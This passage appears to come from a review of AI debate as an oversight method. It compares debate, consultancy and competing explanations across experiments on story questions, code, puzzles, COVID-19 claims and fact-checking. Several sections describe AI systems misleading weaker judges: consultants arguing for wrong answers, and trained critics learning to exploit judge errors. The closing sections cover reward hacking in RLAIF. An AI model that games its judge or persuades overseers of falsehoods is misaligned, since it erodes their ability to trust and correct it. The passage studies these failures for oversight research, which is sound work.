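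The table shows how often the judge was right on 433 test questions, averaged over versions of the models saved at different stages of training. Questions count as easier if the debate model, before it practised against itself, chose to defend the correct answer. About two thirds of the questions are easier by this definition.

| What the judge read | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
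|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy, in which the two sides don't reply to each other, closed seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Four of the seven came from hearing the other side at all, and three from reading both cases together. Debate's remaining two-point lead amounts to about nine questions out of 433. Its lead was 3.7 points on the harder questions, but there were only about 147 of those.

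As the debaters improved with practice, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultants also became more persuasive, winning the judge over 36% of the time at first and 50% at the end, but the judge became no more accurate.

### An opponent during training

Even the last two points may have little to do with replies. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give just one speech each. Nobody can reply in a one-speech debate, so at test time it is identical to double consultancy. The judge was as accurate with these debates as with the longer ones. From about halfway through training, the judge was also more accurate with models trained in debate than with models trained as consultants. This difference was significant in every comparison except those with the final version of the consultant.

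The two sets of models started out level, so the advantage came from how they were trained. During debate training, the judge read each speech next to an opposing one, and an unsupported claim probably looks worse beside a well-supported one. During training in the two-speech version, debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants came to quote 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. The skills debaters learned also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, much more consistently than the consultants' did.

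If developers trained the writers in a system like L-Defense to win, letting the judge compare the two cases during training could discourage persuasive but empty arguments, even if the writers never read each other's work.

The replies may simply have been poor, and an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak test of how much good replies could help. In one debate, about why a family was travelling through space, one side said they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and the other said they wanted to make money. Each began its second speech by claiming that the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The judge could not read the story to check which interpretation was right. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other or the judge did not benefit from the refutations.

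### A second case that does not oppose the first

Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models and hid nothing from the judge. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer. Before any argument, a critic read it and said whether it was correct. The two then made speeches over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

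The researchers compared debate with single consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, and how often the verdict stayed the same when they removed everything after the critic's opening.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Same verdict without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 | 96.3% |
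| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 99.2% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 94.1% |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 | 93.6% |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 86.6% |

Debate helped significantly with the first three pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening. The gain also depended on how well the judge did alone. The gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and to 3.3 when the judge was instead replaced with the 122B model.

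In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own once a critic was present. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. In one case, the critic pointed out in its last speech that a program failed when the input was zero. The correct output was 1, but the program printed 4. This judge still declared the program correct with 99% confidence, claiming that it treated zero as a special case, although it contained no such code.

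In a preliminary experiment, Elasky and colleagues also tried a form of double consultancy on the programming problems. With the larger judge (Qwen3.5 35B), adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7, but the change was not significant (p = 0.24). With the smaller judge (Qwen3 4B), macro-F1 fell from 69.4 to 63.8 (p = 0.003), and simple accuracy fell by 2.4 points, a drop that was not significant (p = 0.087).

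This result is compatible with the good results for double consultancy on the story questions, because the two experiments had different setups. In the story experiment, exactly one of the two answers was correct, so a strong case for one counted against the other. In the programming experiment, each consultant wrote and defended its own program, and the judge graded each program separately. Both programs could be right, or both wrong, so the second consultant gave the judge more advocacy but no argument against the first program. Competing explanations always defend opposite labels, so the story experiment is more relevant to them.

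The critic's opening is in some ways closer to the explanation for *false* in a fact-checking system, because the critic assessed whether the program was correct without having read any argument that it was. But the critic could see the whole program. In fact-checking, the case for *true* may rely on a fact that the writer arguing for *false* has never seen, and that writer could address it only in a reply.

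### Replies in claim verification

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a claim verification system in which the two sides do reply to each other. One model argues that the claim is true, and a second replies that it is false, using the same evidence. After each round, a third model, the moderator, summarises the arguments and ends the debate if neither side has anything new to add. When the debate ends, it picks one of the four AVeriTeC labels.

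One of its examples shows what a reply can contribute. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. The side arguing for the claim pointed out that parliament had rejected amendments that would have required this support. The other side answered that the law already required it and that parliament had rejected the amendments as redundant. A writer who had not seen the first argument could still have quoted the law, but would have had less reason to explain the rejected amendments.

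The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for both debaters and tried different moderators. For the final version, they trained Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator on debates about 3,068 claims from AVeriTeC. An untrained moderator first judged every debate, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the 2,148 debates it judged correctly. For the other 920, they gave another model the correct label and had it write a justification based on the debate. They then trained the moderator to prefer these corrected responses to the original mistakes.

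The table gives accuracy on 500 other claims. These figures are from an earlier version of the paper, and a later version reports different ones.

| Method | Evidence chosen by fact-checkers | Evidence found by a search system |
|---|---|---|
| **No training for the task** | | |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o, majority of three verdicts | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two GPT-4o models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
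| Debate with GPT-4o as moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B trained to give the verdict** | | |
| Direct verdict | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, moderator after the first stage of training | 81.2% | 67.2% |
| Debate, fully trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% |

Without training, debate did much better than a single direct verdict but only about half a point better than two models cooperating. Training made a far bigger difference. The fully trained moderator beat a model trained to give direct verdicts by 3.0 points (15 claims) and 1.8 points (9 claims).

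Even this lead may come from the training method. After the first stage of training, the moderator scored 0.8 points higher than the direct model with the fact-checkers' evidence but 3.0 points lower with retrieved evidence. It moved clearly ahead only after a second stage, in which it learned from its mistakes, and the direct model had no such stage. However, the moderator may have been at a disadvantage in the first stage, because it learned only from claims it had already got right before training.

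The fully trained system was also right on 65.0% of the claims when it received no evidence, compared with 57.6% for the trained direct model. This 7.4-point lead is larger than either of its leads with evidence. The moderator must therefore have learned something besides how to weigh evidence, perhaps which labels are common or which kinds of claims tend to be false.

He and colleagues did not test DebateCV with a fixed number of rounds or with two independently written cases, so their results cannot show what the replies contributed. They report that the untrained Llama moderator made more mistakes in longer debates, but harder claims probably lead to longer debates, so the extra rounds may not have caused the mistakes. This moderator also wrongly chose "conflicting evidence" 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the same model giving a direct verdict. Training reduced the moderator's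 rate to 1.5%. Each debate cost about 2.1 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for a direct verdict from GPT-4o.

Two other fact-checking systems provide indirect evidence that several rounds can help. *MAD-Fact* (2025) checks long answers with a group of models, and its scores fell when each model could speak only once. Its models do not defend assigned sides, though, so this result supports discussion in general. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), each debater can search for new documents after reading its opponent's argument. This was more accurate than searching with the original claim in every round, although the difference was small on one dataset. A reply may be more useful when it brings in new evidence than when it reinterprets evidence that both sides already have.

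### Early tests with people

Two studies from 2022 had already raised doubts about written arguments and replies. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired people to write short arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories, most of them science fiction. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose an answer. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also saw passages the writers had selected. Adding the arguments lowered this to 71.7%. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the two smaller groups of questions.

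Of the 91 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading. The researchers suggested that independent arguments might be the problem, and that debate might need replies that point out specific faults in the other side's case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired writers to attack the existing arguments. The 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with an argument for each answer, and 72.2% after also reading the replies. None of these differences was significant. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing,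 the arguments and replies still made no clear difference.

One of the questions, about an alien ship that has captured some people, suggests that the replies added so little because they repeated points from the original arguments. The wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver the people to bounty hunters. The reply to the argument for this answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But the writer of the argument for the correct answer knew what the wrong answer was, and so had already made this point.

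### What could explain the differences

Much of the disagreement about debate comes from researchers comparing it with different things. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after a debate than after single consultancy, in which they heard only one side. The debate added both the opposing case and the replies, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. In the story experiment with trained models, the opposing case alone accounted for most of the gain.

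How much of the story the judge can see also matters. The human judges could search the story themselves, and the selected passages had already shown them the relevant parts, so the arguments could add little. In the experiment with trained models, the judge saw only what the speakers quoted from the story, so an opposing case was valuable mainly because it contained different quotations.

Writers can also anticipate objections when there are only two possible answers and they know both. Arnesen and colleagues told their consultants to criticise the opposing answer as well as defend their own, so double consultancy already included some rebuttal. L-Defense has no such instruction, but its prompt could include one for the writer arguing for *false* to address the most likely reasons for *true*. This might give some of the benefit of a reply with almost no extra computation.

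To measure what replies add to fact-checking, researchers could have two models write independent cases about the same claims from the same evidence. Each model would then either reply to the other's case or write a second speech without seeing the other's case. The same moderator, trained on examples from both conditions, would judge both. None of these fact-checking studies ran this test.

These experiments mostly used short arguments about a story or a claim, or programs that the critic could read in full. They therefore provide little evidence about cases like the plan with 30 choices, where a writer cannot anticipate every argument.

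## When can a weaker judge pick the true side?

The judge has to work out which side is right, whether or not the two sides reply to each other. Their arguments may be unnecessary for a judge who knows as much as they do and too hard to follow for one who knows far less. Experiments on debate have varied what the judge can read, what the judge already believes and how capable the arguers are.

### Stories the judge could not read

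Debate's early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science fiction stories and judge each other's debates. One debater defended the correct answer to a question and the other defended a wrong one. They could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, but the quotations in each round could cover at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy.

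The judges decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. For a judge who was at 80%, another round improved the score only if it raised that probability above about 83%. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after a change of mind, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled arguers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate was no better than consultancy.

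Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models on the same kind of story. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between having no information about the story and reading all of it.

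Without a hidden text, the benefit was less reliable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article the questions were based on. Nothing was hidden in the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. On the article tasks, debate did better than a judge answering alone without the article, but not better than one who could read it. On the other six, debate had a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone, even when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters.

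Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge did slightly worse if the model had chosen the right answer and much better if it had chosen a wrong one. People who read two explanations instead of one showed a similar tradeoff.

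The experiments with hidden texts resemble competing explanations in that L-Defense also hides the evidence from its judge. But the judges in those experiments could rely on the quotations, whereas L-Defense's classifier has only ChatGPT's retelling. New evidence helps a judge much less if the judge cannot know that it is real.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

In the 2026 experiments on code and puzzles, the judges could read everything. Debate helped in only three of the five pairs of models, those where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critics' initial opinions with the verdicts judges gave after reading only the answer. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic's macro-F1 was 0.7 points above the judge's in one and slightly below it in the other.

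When debate did help, the judge's final score came within three points of what the critic scored alone. In effect, the judge checked the critic's opinion and then adopted it.

In all five pairs, the debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% when checking answers, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help. For debate to help, the critic also had to be better than the judge.

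Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues add that their finding does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides, because their critic was free to agree with the answer. If a critic usually agrees with correct answers, its objection is evidence against an answer even when its argument is poor. With competing explanations, each writer always argues for its assigned label, so the judge learns nothing from which side it takes. CRAVE recovers some of this information by having the language model give a preliminary judgement as well as the two explanations.

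### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges in the story experiments could hardly have an opinion before they started, but people usually have one on public controversies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, and then answered again.

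| Group | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points in the mainstream group (p < 0.01) but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not significant (p = 0.2).

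The rise with debate is probably real. It amounts to a net gain of about 31 correct answers in 448 sessions, in which about 117 people changed their minds. If those changes had been random, the net gain would typically have been about √117, or 11, in either direction. The fall with consultancy is a different matter. The researchers attach p < 0.01 to it in a chart caption, but it amounts to only six answers, with about 164 changes of mind, so it could easily be chance. (Each person judged several claims, which makes both estimates rough.)

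Consultancy still changed people's minds. Consultants who argued for the truth persuaded about three quarters of the people who started out wrong, while those who argued for a falsehood persuaded about half of the people who started out right. These effects roughly cancelled out. People gave up correct answers less often in debates. Among those with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

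In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a similar experiment on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across all conditions, and each participant saw only one session.

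Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple comparisons) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy (p = 1.0). This is weaker support for debate than it first appears, because the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give. If unsure people had simply guessed again, their accuracy would have drifted back up towards 50%. The debate percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50% and about 1.2 above the final score for consultancy.

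The researchers also tested whether a debate on one statement helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but this increase was not significant either.

Counting votes increased the gain. Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and took each group's majority answer, which was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both rises). If three people vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

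3p² − 2p³.

In the two conditions that supplied the votes, individual accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. From these figures, the formula predicts that accuracy under voting would rise from 46% to 66%, close to what the researchers observed. Voting amplifies individual tendencies, so it would lower accuracy if debates misled most judges. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

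Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate when the researchers had not told them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
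| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy just missed statistical significance, and consultancy lowered its accuracy slightly more (p = 0.041). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that these models had already learned most of the facts in training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's accuracy rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell, even though they started at almost the same level. They also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar to the debaters to benefit, and that the smallest models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. This second explanation is a guess, because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

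They also instructed some models to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. In the same instructions, they told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it revises a belief.

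Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Making the copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Discussion helped only in panels of seven drawn from different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006).

In the COVID-19 experiment, every kind of model judge did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and up to 78.5% when it played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that the COVID-19 debaters had sources to cite, while a debater defending a false statement about supersonic flight had to come up with its own support.

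### Arguing against one's own view

In most systems that use competing explanations, a single model writes both. If the model has a view on the claim, one of the explanations must argue against that view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects how well models argue. The researchers collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, each defending both sides in turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

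The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry scores that ART uses. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed.

However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told what their writers believed, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's beliefs. It found them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes effort and can produce more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it applies to AI.

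Models may have won more often when defending their own beliefs simply because the judge often shared those beliefs. In these debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model defended it. The judge and the debaters probably share many moral views because they learned from similar text and human feedback.

If the effect holds for factual claims, it is a problem for systems in which one model argues for both labels. The model would argue more persuasively for the label it already believed, so comparing the two arguments would mostly reproduce its direct verdict, including any mistakes. A judge who rewarded clarity and detail could instead favour the label the model disbelieved. Either way, the difference between the two texts would not directly indicate which label is true.

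The experiment with Wikipedia claims fits the first possibility, since people who read both explanations did little better than chance on the claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got wrong. Researchers could test this more directly by recording the writer's own verdict on each claim and then rating its cases for both labels. If the case for the correct label were better only when the writer's verdict was also correct, the second explanation would add little information.

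The results are more encouraging when the debate is about a story the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models and found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. This advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so better debaters made judges more accurate rather than less. With consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. But the debaters could read the story, and the correct answer had real quotations to support it.

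### Training on the judge's verdicts

Of these experiments, only the one by Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to train the arguers, as in the original proposal. Developers already train models on other models' verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score from the judge without doing the task well.

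Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts each time, so if six favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

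Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic made accuracy level off instead of falling, and raised its peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

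In the same study, letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the normal judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the reply raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. Replies may therefore be most useful to a judge who cannot solve the problem alone.

When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two separate solutions to the same problem, reward hacking set in faster than with one solution. This suggests that comparison alone does not keep a judge reliable during training, although it is not a test of competing explanations because the two solutions did not have to disagree. In preliminary runs, using a critic that was not trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

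Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors, and the researchers had to limit the length of critiques to control this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a misleading critique does little harm as long as the solver's answers improve. That would not be acceptable in a fact-checking system that publishes its explanations, because readers would see the misleading text.

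The mathematics problems had definite answers, and the judge was closely related to the model it was judging. The results could be different for disputed claims, or when a person judges a far more capable system.

Convincing a judge of the truth can be hard even for a model that can identify it. In a further experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.
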